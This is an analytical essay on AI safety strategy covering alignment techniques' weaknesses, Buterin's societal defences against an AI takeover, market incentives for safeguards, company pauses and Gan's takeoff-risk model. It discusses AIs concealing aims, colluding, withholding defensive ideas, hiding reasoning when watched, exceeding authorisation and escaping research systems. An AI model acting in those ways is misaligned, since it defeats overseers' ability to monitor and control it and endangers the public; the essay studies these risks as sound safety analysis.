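In the table, "fails" means the technique has a real chance of failing under that condition, and "holds" means the condition poses no particular problem for it. Dung and Mai's table and text are inconsistent about whether iterated amplification is vulnerable to concealed aims and collusion, so both entries are "unclear" here.

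| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Iterated amplification | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept a high cost | Holds | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in jumps | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds | Unclear |
| AI conceals its aims from early in training | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Unclear | Holds |
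| AIs collude | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Unclear | Unclear |
| Training on one narrow bad task spoils behaviour generally | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |

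Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are all cheap and fit the way companies already train models. They also share five of the seven weaknesses, so using all three gives much less protection than three methods with separate weaknesses would. Shah and colleagues concentrate on methods that developers can easily apply to current training, because they think powerful AI could arrive by 2030 and other approaches might not be ready. This is sensible for a company that may have little time, but it also makes the company more likely to choose methods that share many weaknesses.

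Dung and Mai recommend more work on combining debate with representation engineering. At least one should work under six of the seven conditions, but both could fail if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether debate works in practice.

Their argument for this pair is weaker than it appears, because several of the conditions could occur together. Debate is vulnerable to collusion, and representation engineering is vulnerable to an AI that conceals its aims. An AI with hidden aims has an obvious reason to collude with another one, so both weaknesses may well appear together and defeat both techniques.

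According to Dung and Mai, Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses but cost the most. Private companies probably won't pay for them for fear of falling behind, so Dung and Mai suggest publicly funded programmes. They think Scientist AI is the more practical of the two because it doesn't need people to break down every task. They also want more research on how aligned behaviour carries over to new situations, since six of the seven techniques depend on it. Even a technique that nobody uses now could be worth developing as a reserve, for example in case AIs begin to resist shutdown. But some of these techniques assume different ways of building an AI, so a company may not be able to combine them all in one system.

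Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It identifies ways techniques could fail but doesn't estimate how often they would, so we can't use it to estimate *c*. It also covers only methods of building a safer model, leaving out testing, monitoring and governance. Dung and Mai consider these promising additions because they differ so much from the techniques in the table. A set of safeguards that includes them may well be more diverse than the table suggests, provided that the monitors don't share the flaws of the AIs they watch.

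### Society's own defences

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, makes perhaps the most detailed case for the outermost layer in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI acquires almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. The scenario also has people curing cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that a civilisation capable of that could also install air filters and sensors in its buildings.

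Buterin's biological defences also combine several layers. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light might cut the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of four. Tests that detect infection within hours might cut it by another factor of three, and modest improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these make a factor of 18, and Buterin gives a range of roughly 10 to 20. He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

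Measles is a demanding case because each infected person infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Stopping an outbreak would require cutting transmission by about that factor. An 18-fold cut would be just about enough, but a tenfold cut would leave each infected person infecting more than one other. If people ignored the tests, the remaining measures would cut transmission only sixfold. As with any layered safeguards, the factors multiply only if each measure works when people need it. Buterin also expects widespread genetic monitoring to detect a new disease that spreads quietly, which would remove much of the advantage of surprise.

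He thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. That is a much lower standard than stopping every attack, and he doesn't claim that people would win such a war easily. But deterrence works only if the AI values what it has and can't find a safer way to attack.

These defences would be useless if Consensus-1 could switch them off, so Buterin lists three further conditions. Many local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must not be able to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking. And it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

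Buterin admits that he is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security experts. In the short term, an attacker with exclusive access to a superhuman bug-finder would have a large advantage. But if software developers had equally good tools, they could find the bugs before releasing a program. He expects some bugs to survive in less important software, and in cases where people can't say precisely what they want a program to do. Neither exception should apply to the systems that keep people alive, though protecting those would also require hardware that people can verify. This protection depends on defenders getting the tools in time and using them on old systems as well as new ones.

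Buterin proposes defending people against persuasion by giving them AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have the help of an analyst that is only slightly less capable. He thinks getting everybody to use one would be very hard, but that equipping the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions is more realistic.

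Yudkowsky doubts that defences would arrive before the harm. In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), he asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. This is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that defence naturally stays ahead. It is a weaker objection to the hope of learning from failures that most people survive, but Buterin's defences would have to be in place before the first serious attack.

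### Would the same AIs build the defences?

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, raises the main objection to Buterin's argument in the same discussion. The best defensive technology in *AI 2027* would come from the AIs, and all the best AIs belong to one coalition. Those AIs could fail to invent a defence that stood in the way of a takeover, or supply a poor version of it. Kokotajlo similarly notes that in the scenario's worse ending, the leading company never works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so nobody has loyal personal AIs to hand out.

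Tom Davidson suggests a way to catch an AI that holds back good ideas. Employees at an AI company could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts to make a separate list. If the experts listed a great idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence of misalignment, and developers could train the AI not to hold back. Davidson doubts that a company would go to this much trouble and isn't sure how much it would help. The human experts would at least provide a separate check, but they could only notice that an idea was missing if people were able to think of it.

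Kokotajlo expects the evidence to be too ambiguous. A misaligned AI could pursue many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. Some employees might become suspicious, but they couldn't easily persuade the rest. He compares them to members of the public who think OpenAI should adopt better safeguards against the concentration of power. Those people can list reforms that the company isn't making, but this hasn't persuaded everybody that the company has bad intentions.

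Lukas Finnveden replies that pressure from the whole company would be much more effective than pressure from a few outsiders. Kokotajlo accepts this and says he was imagining leaders who trusted their AI and perhaps a few worried junior employees. By the end of the exchange, the disagreement is mostly about whether the leaders would be suspicious enough to look for sabotage. Suspicious leaders would probably learn something from comparing lists, though it might not be enough.

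### How many independent AIs are there?

Buterin's defences need AIs that don't share the attacker's aims and aren't far behind it in ability. One company's AI could then check another's work, or supply a defence the other had withheld. He therefore opposes a race to build one dominant AI, even a well-intentioned one, because nobody else could resist that AI if it turned out to be misaligned. He also thinks hostility to openly available AI models becomes more dangerous if safety depends on a balance of power, though he doesn't want to speed up frontier research merely because it is open. Kokotajlo agrees about open models and the danger of a single dominant AI.

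AIs from different companies may not fail independently. Suppose five companies lead the field and each has a 70% chance of producing a misaligned AI. If the chances are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the five AIs is aligned. If the companies all use the same method, and the AIs are all aligned or all misaligned depending on whether it has a flaw, the chance is only 30%. Demski thinks the real world is closer to the second case. He argues that even hundreds or thousands of leading companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, and that training on one AI's data has already made another AI act like it.

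His argument is plausible, but he doesn't measure how similar the AIs are. Researchers could measure this by giving models from different companies the same cases and counting how often they fail together. If two models each missed 10% of the dangerous actions in a test, 1% of the actions would get past both models with independent errors, and 10% would with identical errors. Mistakes on ordinary exam questions would be a poor substitute, since two models could make similar mistakes in chemistry and still be good at detecting each other's misconduct. Similar accidents at different companies would also be weak evidence of similarity, since they could come from similar models, similarly careless testing or both.

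Having many AIs with different aims might not protect people. Finnveden expects that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter suggests that one of them might instead help people defeat the others in return for a larger share. Thane Ruthenis replies that people couldn't enforce such a bargain, or trust any tool the AI gave them for enforcing it. People would therefore need at least one capable AI reliably on their side, not just many AIs that disagree with one another.

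An aligned AI would also have to be close enough in capability to the leading AI to help defend against it. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lead could be decisive. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the most advanced one, but he expects aligning an AI to set a company back by more than that. Davidson answers that an AI takeover would take years of physical construction, so a defender six months behind might still be in time to stop it. His argument is convincing for attacks that need factories or robots on a large scale. But an AI that could succeed mainly by hacking and persuasion would have much less to build, so defenders would have less time.

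## Do market pressures pay for safeguards or wear them down?

A company that delays releasing an AI to align it better may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Private firms build most of the safeguards described above, so how strong those safeguards are depends partly on whether caution is profitable.

Market pressures can strengthen safeguards or weaken them. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer notices and may switch to another product. Victims can sue, insurers can charge more after a claim, and regulators can ban a product from sale. All of this gives the firm a reason to fix the fault. But a firm also loses business if it releases a model three months after its competitors. And unless a law makes it pay, it has little financial reason to prevent harms to people who aren't its customers, which economists call externalities, or harms that appear years after the sale.

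AI companies' past spending is consistent with this. On their site AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that alignment has been pivotal to AI's commercial success, which makes sense because a model that ignores its instructions is hard to sell. Companies have invested far less in what Narayanan and Kapoor call control, meaning protections outside the model, such as restricting its internet access. Customers benefit directly from a helpful model, but very few would choose a chatbot because its maker tests it on isolated computers.

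### Will ordinary business do the research?

Buck Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work...*, argues that a slow takeoff would give companies a commercial reason to work on alignment. Weaker AIs would become a very big business before anybody built a dangerous one. Many alignment problems would then show up in ordinary products, and a great many engineers would work on them because their employers want the products to work. In a fast takeoff, he argues, the danger of an AI takeover would never look much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people who already worry about it would have to do most of the alignment research.

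Shlegeris expected companies to adopt simple versions of several alignment methods without prompting from safety researchers. For example, a firm that trains a system to answer questions will obviously use its existing systems to help judge the answers. He was less sure that companies would push these methods to their limits, and feared the people in charge would not always be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead. He therefore advised safety researchers to identify the parts of the problem that industry would neglect and work on those.

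John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that the problems would appear early but that companies would train their systems to conceal them. When people rate a model's answers, the model learns to avoid the faults they notice but not the ones they miss. Hidden faults don't make a product look worse, so the products that seem most successful will tend to be the ones whose faults are hidden.

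Shlegeris answered that people who used somewhat misaligned systems every day would notice the misalignment. He thought most machine learning researchers agreed that Facebook's news feed, for example, optimized for clicks in a way people disliked, and that they knew this largely from using it. He also expected small catastrophes to make the larger risk more obvious. He added that many people had become more worried about AI over the previous five years simply because they had seen it do more, even though they would never have claimed beforehand that it couldn't do those things.

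Wentworth drew the opposite lesson from the news feed. Users disliked a feed that chased clicks, so Facebook changed what it measured. Echo chambers were harder to spot because each user liked his own feed, but people could see the effect on others and pressed Facebook to act. If nobody traced a harm back to the feed, nobody would press Facebook to fix it. Wentworth also thought that fixing visible problems could create hidden ones. In his view, Facebook responded to misinformation by promoting an official account of events that was often wrong itself, and its errors were harder to detect because most official sources repeated them.

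Another commenter, Donald Hobson, doubted that industrial work would help much, even if there were plenty of it. He imagined engineers fixing a self-driving car's behaviour with 1,001 patches, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs. The car drives reasonably well in the end, but almost nothing the engineers learned applies to a different and more capable AI.

Events in 2026 support Shlegeris's view that people would notice the risk of AI takeover. Wentworth had predicted that this risk would never look much more obvious than it did in 2022. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into another company, and calls to slow down have reached the general public. Rodriguez (2026) reports in a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast.

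Wentworth's point about hidden faults is harder to dismiss. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that somebody was reading. A company could therefore fix every fault its tests revealed and still leave serious ones behind, though these results don't show that commercial training taught Astra to hide anything. Wentworth's argument applies to misbehaviour that developers try to train away, and is much weaker if they cut the model's internet access instead.

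### Two firms and the price of caution

Even if both problems and remedies are in plain view, competition can stop firms from paying for the remedies. Suppose two AI firms share a market and each decides every year whether to pay for safeguards or cut them. The numbers below are invented, in millions of dollars if you like:

- each firm earns 10 from sales if both make the same choice;
- safeguards cost a firm 2;
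- a firm that cuts them while its rival pays can release its products earlier, and takes 3 in sales from the rival;
- each firm that cuts adds a 5% chance of a serious accident, which would cost each firm 60, because customers would lose trust in the whole industry, and would cost outsiders 400.

On average, then, both firms lose 3 and outsiders lose 20 for each decision to cut safeguards. The table shows what the firms earn after these expected losses.

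| | Firm B pays | Firm B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A pays** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 2, B earns 10 |
| **Firm A cuts** | A earns 10, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma. If B pays for safeguards, A earns 10 by cutting them and 8 by paying. If B cuts, A earns 4 by cutting and 2 by paying. A therefore earns 2 more by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 8 each by paying, and outsiders bear an expected loss of 40.

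Neither firm has to be reckless for this to happen. Without sales to win from a rival, a firm that cut its safeguards would save 2 but lose 3 on average, so it would pay for them out of self-interest. Delay weakens this incentive. Suppose the accident would happen ten years later and the firm discounts future losses by 10% a year. It would then treat a loss of 60 as one of about 23, or about 1.2 on average. That is less than the 2 it would save, so it would cut its safeguards even if it had no rival.

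Customers can reverse the result if they can tell which firm is careful. If 3 in sales moved to the careful firm instead of the early one, a firm that cut safeguards while its rival paid for them would earn 4 instead of 8. Paying for safeguards would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. Markets can therefore be quite good at removing faults that customers notice but bad at removing others.

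Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it does to outsiders. If a court charged the full 400 to the firm that caused the accident, cutting safeguards would cost that firm another 20 on average and gain it only 2. Damages of a little over 40, about a tenth of the harm, would be enough to deter it. But if the firm could pay only 30 before going bankrupt, its expected damages would be 1.5 and it would still gain by cutting safeguards. The victims also have to show who caused the harm, and they need a working court. Liability is therefore much better at deterring moderate accidents than an AI takeover, which no firm could pay for and perhaps nobody could sue over.

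Regulators can set a common rule before an accident happens. A fine of 5 for cutting safeguards would lead both firms to pay for them, provided that inspectors always caught offenders. If inspectors caught only one offender in three, the expected fine would be about 1.7, and both firms would cut safeguards again. Each firm would earn 8 under a well-enforced rule and 4 without one, so both have a selfish reason to ask for it. A company can therefore sincerely want regulation and still cut its own safeguards until the rule takes effect.

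The firms might also manage without a regulator, because they face the same choice every year. Each could keep paying for safeguards as long as the other did. A firm that broke the arrangement would gain 2 in the first year and lose 4 in each later year, once its rival had started cutting safeguards too. This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing and a single year's advantage isn't decisive. Rodriguez gives a reason to doubt the second condition. If a competitor's AIs could do all of its research, a company that paused for a month might fall several months behind, and the gap could keep growing.

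### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2025, according to Rodriguez, OpenAI updated its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI gave up nothing when it adopted the clause, which also gave rivals some notice of how the company might respond to them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, moved in a similar direction in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes the pledge much weaker, since companies are most tempted to skip precautions in a close race.

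Such conditions look like the arrangement in which each firm pays for safeguards as long as the other does. That arrangement is stable because firms want to avoid retaliation. With many competitors, though, the most careless one may be a newcomer that has little to lose when the others lower their standards, and its behaviour frees all of them to do so. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the critical blog Tech Trenches, makes the opposite complaint about Anthropic's later pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. It argues that Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse.

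### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has nevertheless stopped work more than once. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the first slowdown to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might be critically dangerous at hacking. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

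OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Before the break-in, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all such runs with its more capable models, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power required. A recurring expense of that size is stronger evidence that a company will pay for safeguards than a two-week pause is.

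The same week, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the safety rules that contain the clause about rivals. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dated from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds described in it.

In the first slowdown, uncertainty about safety delayed Astra by weeks but didn't stop its release. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level for hacking and said it needed stronger safeguards. Rodriguez calls the pause expensive and admirable, but adds that the researchers who tested Astra told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and that the company released it anyway. Competition probably isn't the only explanation, since OpenAI may have thought its other safeguards were good enough.

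A second pause followed within the month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, it had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

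In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Dropping the release was a commercial sacrifice, but OpenAI also had good business reasons to take this fault seriously, since customers would dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions.

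Both pauses fit the optimistic account fairly well, since a visible failure led the company to spend money on preventing another. They give less support to the idea that safeguards will stay ahead of danger, because each pause began only after an AI had escaped, and the first round of repairs did not prevent a second escape. InfoCom reports that OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In the two-firm example, each firm needs that information before it can trust the other to keep paying for safeguards.

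### Anthropic's delay and the race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. He said Anthropic had tried to create a "race to the top" instead, by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially and by getting companies to compete on safety. But he had become convinced that this wasn't enough and that companies must also improve their models more slowly.

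Amodei gave an example of how such a race works in his sequel, published on 30 November. thezvi quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In the terms of the example above, a safeguard that costs 2 may be worth buying if it attracts staff worth 3.

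thezvi likes this mechanism but notes that recruits may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them in order to seem a good fit. His larger objection is that Anthropic's strategy requires it to race towards superintelligence as well, which encourages others to do the same. If the best practices in the industry are still far from adequate, as he believes, a race to the top may do more harm than good.

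Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, insists that the size of the risk depends on developers' and societies' choices. He announced in the essay that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and Amodei will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

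Anthropic is using the time to move staff to safety and security. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have left capability work for those teams, more than 100 others are following, and the company has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help make later models more capable, although safety research is exempt.

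If Anthropic really did accept a delay that its rivals had not matched, the prediction from the simple two-firm example was wrong. Perhaps Anthropic's reputation is worth more to it than the lost time, or its leaders care about more than profit. The delay, which affected a future product, may also be a smaller sacrifice than it seems. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders cannot check either the original start date or the new one, and that Anthropic had released new models as recently as 9 November.

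The blogger also found an earlier mention of a delay. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed in October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently postponed pretraining a model by more than a month. It listed this among the risks to the business, and warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A false statement in the prospectus could have had legal consequences, so even this critic believes that some delay took place.

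Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to WPXI. But Tech Trenches notes that a major index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced many funds to buy the shares. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors reward caution, though it does suggest that six weeks didn't worry them much.

Amodei's own account makes it doubtful that any of this will last. He describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also says self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public. He wants a law that would let regulators block the training or release of unacceptably risky models, while leaving companies liable for the harm they cause. That would combine both remedies in the two-firm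 example.

A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders called for common safety standards. InfoCom reports that they want companies to be able to keep developing more capable models without putting the more careful companies at a disadvantage. As the example suggests, two fierce competitors were asking for much the same thing, though neither has got it yet. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an agreement with China as well as American law.

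### The White House accord

The American government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, amid growing public concern about AI safety, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* lists the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the auditor's findings.

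The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. Mondaq adds that it doesn't name the auditors or specify in any technical detail what they must test. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump described the approach as "self-policing". In June he had ordered a voluntary system under which the government would examine frontier models before release, and the law firm sees the accord as a move towards lighter regulation.

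On 3 December, US officials met the accord's signatories, who agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and would aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date.

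A promise with no penalty for breaking it doesn't change the numbers in the two-firm table. An honest audit could still change them indirectly, by letting customers, insurers and rival firms see who has skimped on safeguards. That would happen only if the auditors checked the safeguards that matter and people outside the company learned what they found.

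## Does a slower takeoff lower the total risk?

A slower takeoff gives people more time to make AI safe, but they also spend longer living with AI that isn't safe yet. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe stays the same, a longer takeoff is more dangerous. At 1% a year, the total risk is 26% over 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰) and 63% over a century.

The total risk is much lower if the yearly risk falls over time, and a gradual takeoff is safe only if it falls fast enough. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every five years. The total then stays below 8% however long the takeoff lasts, because the later years add almost nothing. If the yearly risk halves only every 20 years, the total eventually reaches about 25%.

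A slower takeoff may not lower the total risk by itself. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that nobody can guarantee in general that an AI will behave well in every situation, and that even rare failures add up when AI is widely used. If each AI's yearly chance of causing a disaster halved every five years while the number of AIs doubled, the total yearly risk would stay the same. The mathematical results Großmann relies on concern worst cases, so they don't rule out very low failure rates in practice, but they support his conclusion that safety is a continuing task.

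### Gan's model of a takeoff

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the ways in which delay helps from the ways in which it hurts. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures danger as a hazard, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The formula is

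hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

- F is the capability of the most advanced AI. It runs from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when AI beats the top human experts at virtually every mental task.
- h(F) is the monthly danger of having an AI of that capability in use. Gan calls this state hazard. It continues even if nobody builds anything stronger.
- k(F) is the danger of moving to a stronger AI whose properties nobody knows yet, per unit of capability gained. Multiplying it by the speed of progress gives a monthly figure, which Gan calls step hazard.
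- S is accumulated safety knowledge, such as methods for aligning and testing AIs. At the start S is 0 and e^(−S) is 1, so there is no protection. Each 0.69 that researchers add to S halves both kinds of hazard.

We get the total risk by adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff. If the sum is H, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

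Suppose safety research achieves nothing. Developers who progress at half the speed spend twice as long at each level of capability, so the total state hazard doubles. They still take the same steps, so the total step hazard stays the same. Slowing down evenly would then only add risk. A slowdown lowers the total risk when safety knowledge grows enough in the extra time to outweigh the added state hazard.

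In Gan's baseline, the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months. The hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 at the end, a rate that would give about a 70% chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month.

These figures are inputs to a scenario, and nobody has estimated them from data. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan assumes three quarters of the hazard comes in the upper half of the capability range, which AI passes after about 15 months in the scenario. Other estimates of the overall risk are much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%.

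The rate at which safety knowledge grows is also partly a guess, because nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The AI Futures Project judged that a strict system of safety cases would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that S would have to grow by 0.086 a month to produce the 40%. At that rate, each month of research removes about 8% of all later hazard.

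### What happens if the takeoff takes twice as long?

We can see how the terms interact in a simplified case. Suppose h, k and the speed of progress are constant, and S grows by 0.086 a month. If the takeoff lasts T months, the speed is 1/T and the totals are:

total state hazard = h × (1 − e^(−0.086T)) / 0.086

total step hazard = (k / T) × (1 − e^(−0.086T)) / 0.086

Lengthening the takeoff from 18 to 36 months raises the total state hazard by only 21%, because researchers have already removed most of the danger before the extra months begin. The total step hazard falls by 39%, because developers take many of the steps later, when they know more about safety. The table assumes that state and step hazards each make up half the total hazard in the 18-month takeoff, and that the total risk there is 75%.

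| Length of takeoff | State hazard | Step hazard | Total hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 75% |
| 36 months | 0.84 | 0.42 | 1.26 | 72% |
| 5 years | 0.88 | 0.26 | 1.14 | 68% |
| 10 years | 0.88 | 0.13 | 1.01 | 64% |
| No limit | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 59% |

Doubling the length of the takeoff adds 18 months but cuts the total hazard by only 9%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. Even an endless takeoff would leave a 59% risk, because AI in this example is already dangerous at the start, before researchers have had time to learn much.

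The result is also sensitive to the assumptions. The next table shows the risk of a 36-month takeoff under different assumptions. The risk of an 18-month takeoff is still 75% in every row.

| Change to the simplified case | Chance of catastrophe over 36 months |
|---|---|
| No change | 72% |
| Safety knowledge grows twice as fast | 66% |
| Safety knowledge grows 30% more slowly | 75% |
| Safety research achieves nothing | 88% |
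| All the danger comes from taking steps | 57% |
| All the danger comes from AIs already in use | 81% |
| Step hazard grows with the square of speed | 65% |

Doubling the length of the takeoff leaves the total risk unchanged if safety research is about 30% less productive than Gan assumes, and raises it if research is even less productive. Delay also raises the total risk if more than about 65% of the danger comes from AIs already in use. But delay helps more if hurrying is especially dangerous, for example because developers who are twice as rushed skip more than twice as many checks. The row with the square of speed represents this possibility.

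Much of the risk in an economically driven takeoff may be state hazard. Gan's h depends only on the AI's capability, but firms would deploy more AIs and give them more responsibility, which could make each month more dangerous even if the most advanced model did not improve. If the takeoff is slow only because firms adopt AI slowly, h may start lower, but the extra time would bring its full benefit only if researchers used it for safety work.

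### When is a month of delay worth most?

The simplified case treats every month alike, but in Gan's full model the early months are much safer than the late ones. That makes the timing of a delay very important. Gan values a month of delay at any point as

value = m × A − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in that month, A is the hazard still to come, and w is the hazard of keeping the current AI in use for another month. At the start, the current AI has a state hazard of only about 0.002 a month and nearly all the danger lies ahead. A month's delay then removes about 0.12 from a total hazard of 1.39. The value falls as the takeoff goes on and becomes negative at month 15.9, because the current AI is already dangerous and there is little danger left for new knowledge to prevent.

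The risk also depends on how developers use the time. In the baseline, they put 50% of their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. If they moved the capability share into safety during a 12-month pause at the start, then proceeded at their original pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 15%. In the simplified case, it fell by only three points. Safety research runs about twice as fast during this pause, and developers gain the knowledge before the AI is very dangerous.

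The 15% estimate depends on early lessons still applying to much stronger AIs. If half of that knowledge became useless during the takeoff, the same pause would leave a risk of about 31%. If stronger AIs also made safety research three times as productive by the end, the best time to pause would be month 9, which would leave a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing at once. So a later pause can be better if researchers need advanced AIs to learn from, though the gain here is small.

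A later pause also becomes more attractive if the danger continues after the takeoff. Gan's baseline assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, perhaps because a top-level AI still under control can help align its successors. People who expect to muddle through indefinitely can't assume that the danger ends then. For them, a longer takeoff would have to produce AI that is safe enough to live with for a very long time.

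A pause can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything from it. Gan assumes that the available computing power doubles every six months, whatever developers do, so after a 12-month pause they could move faster and spend less time at the later, more dangerous levels. If the pause came at the start and safety research achieved nothing, the risk would still fall by almost five points. But this assumes that doubling the speed only doubles the monthly step hazard. If the hazard rises by more than that, the faster progress after the pause could cancel the benefit or even increase the risk.

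Slowing the whole takeoff can raise the total risk if safety research achieves nothing. A rule that cut capability research enough to stretch the takeoff from 18 to 30 months would raise the risk by about five points. A rule that made developers do their research with models from 21 months earlier would raise it by about 17 points, because it slows progress most near the end.

Even a limit on monthly risk can still allow a high total risk. Gan considers a limit of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, which would add up to a total risk of 77% if they all stayed at the limit for 30 months. The total risk in Gan's simulations is much lower, because the monthly risk stays well below the limit for most of the takeoff. But without any safety knowledge, the final AI's monthly risk would be about 57 times the limit. Developers would need 17 months to learn enough to meet the limit, even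 if they put all their computing power into safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the baseline, no schedule with a delay of 12 months or less can meet the limit.

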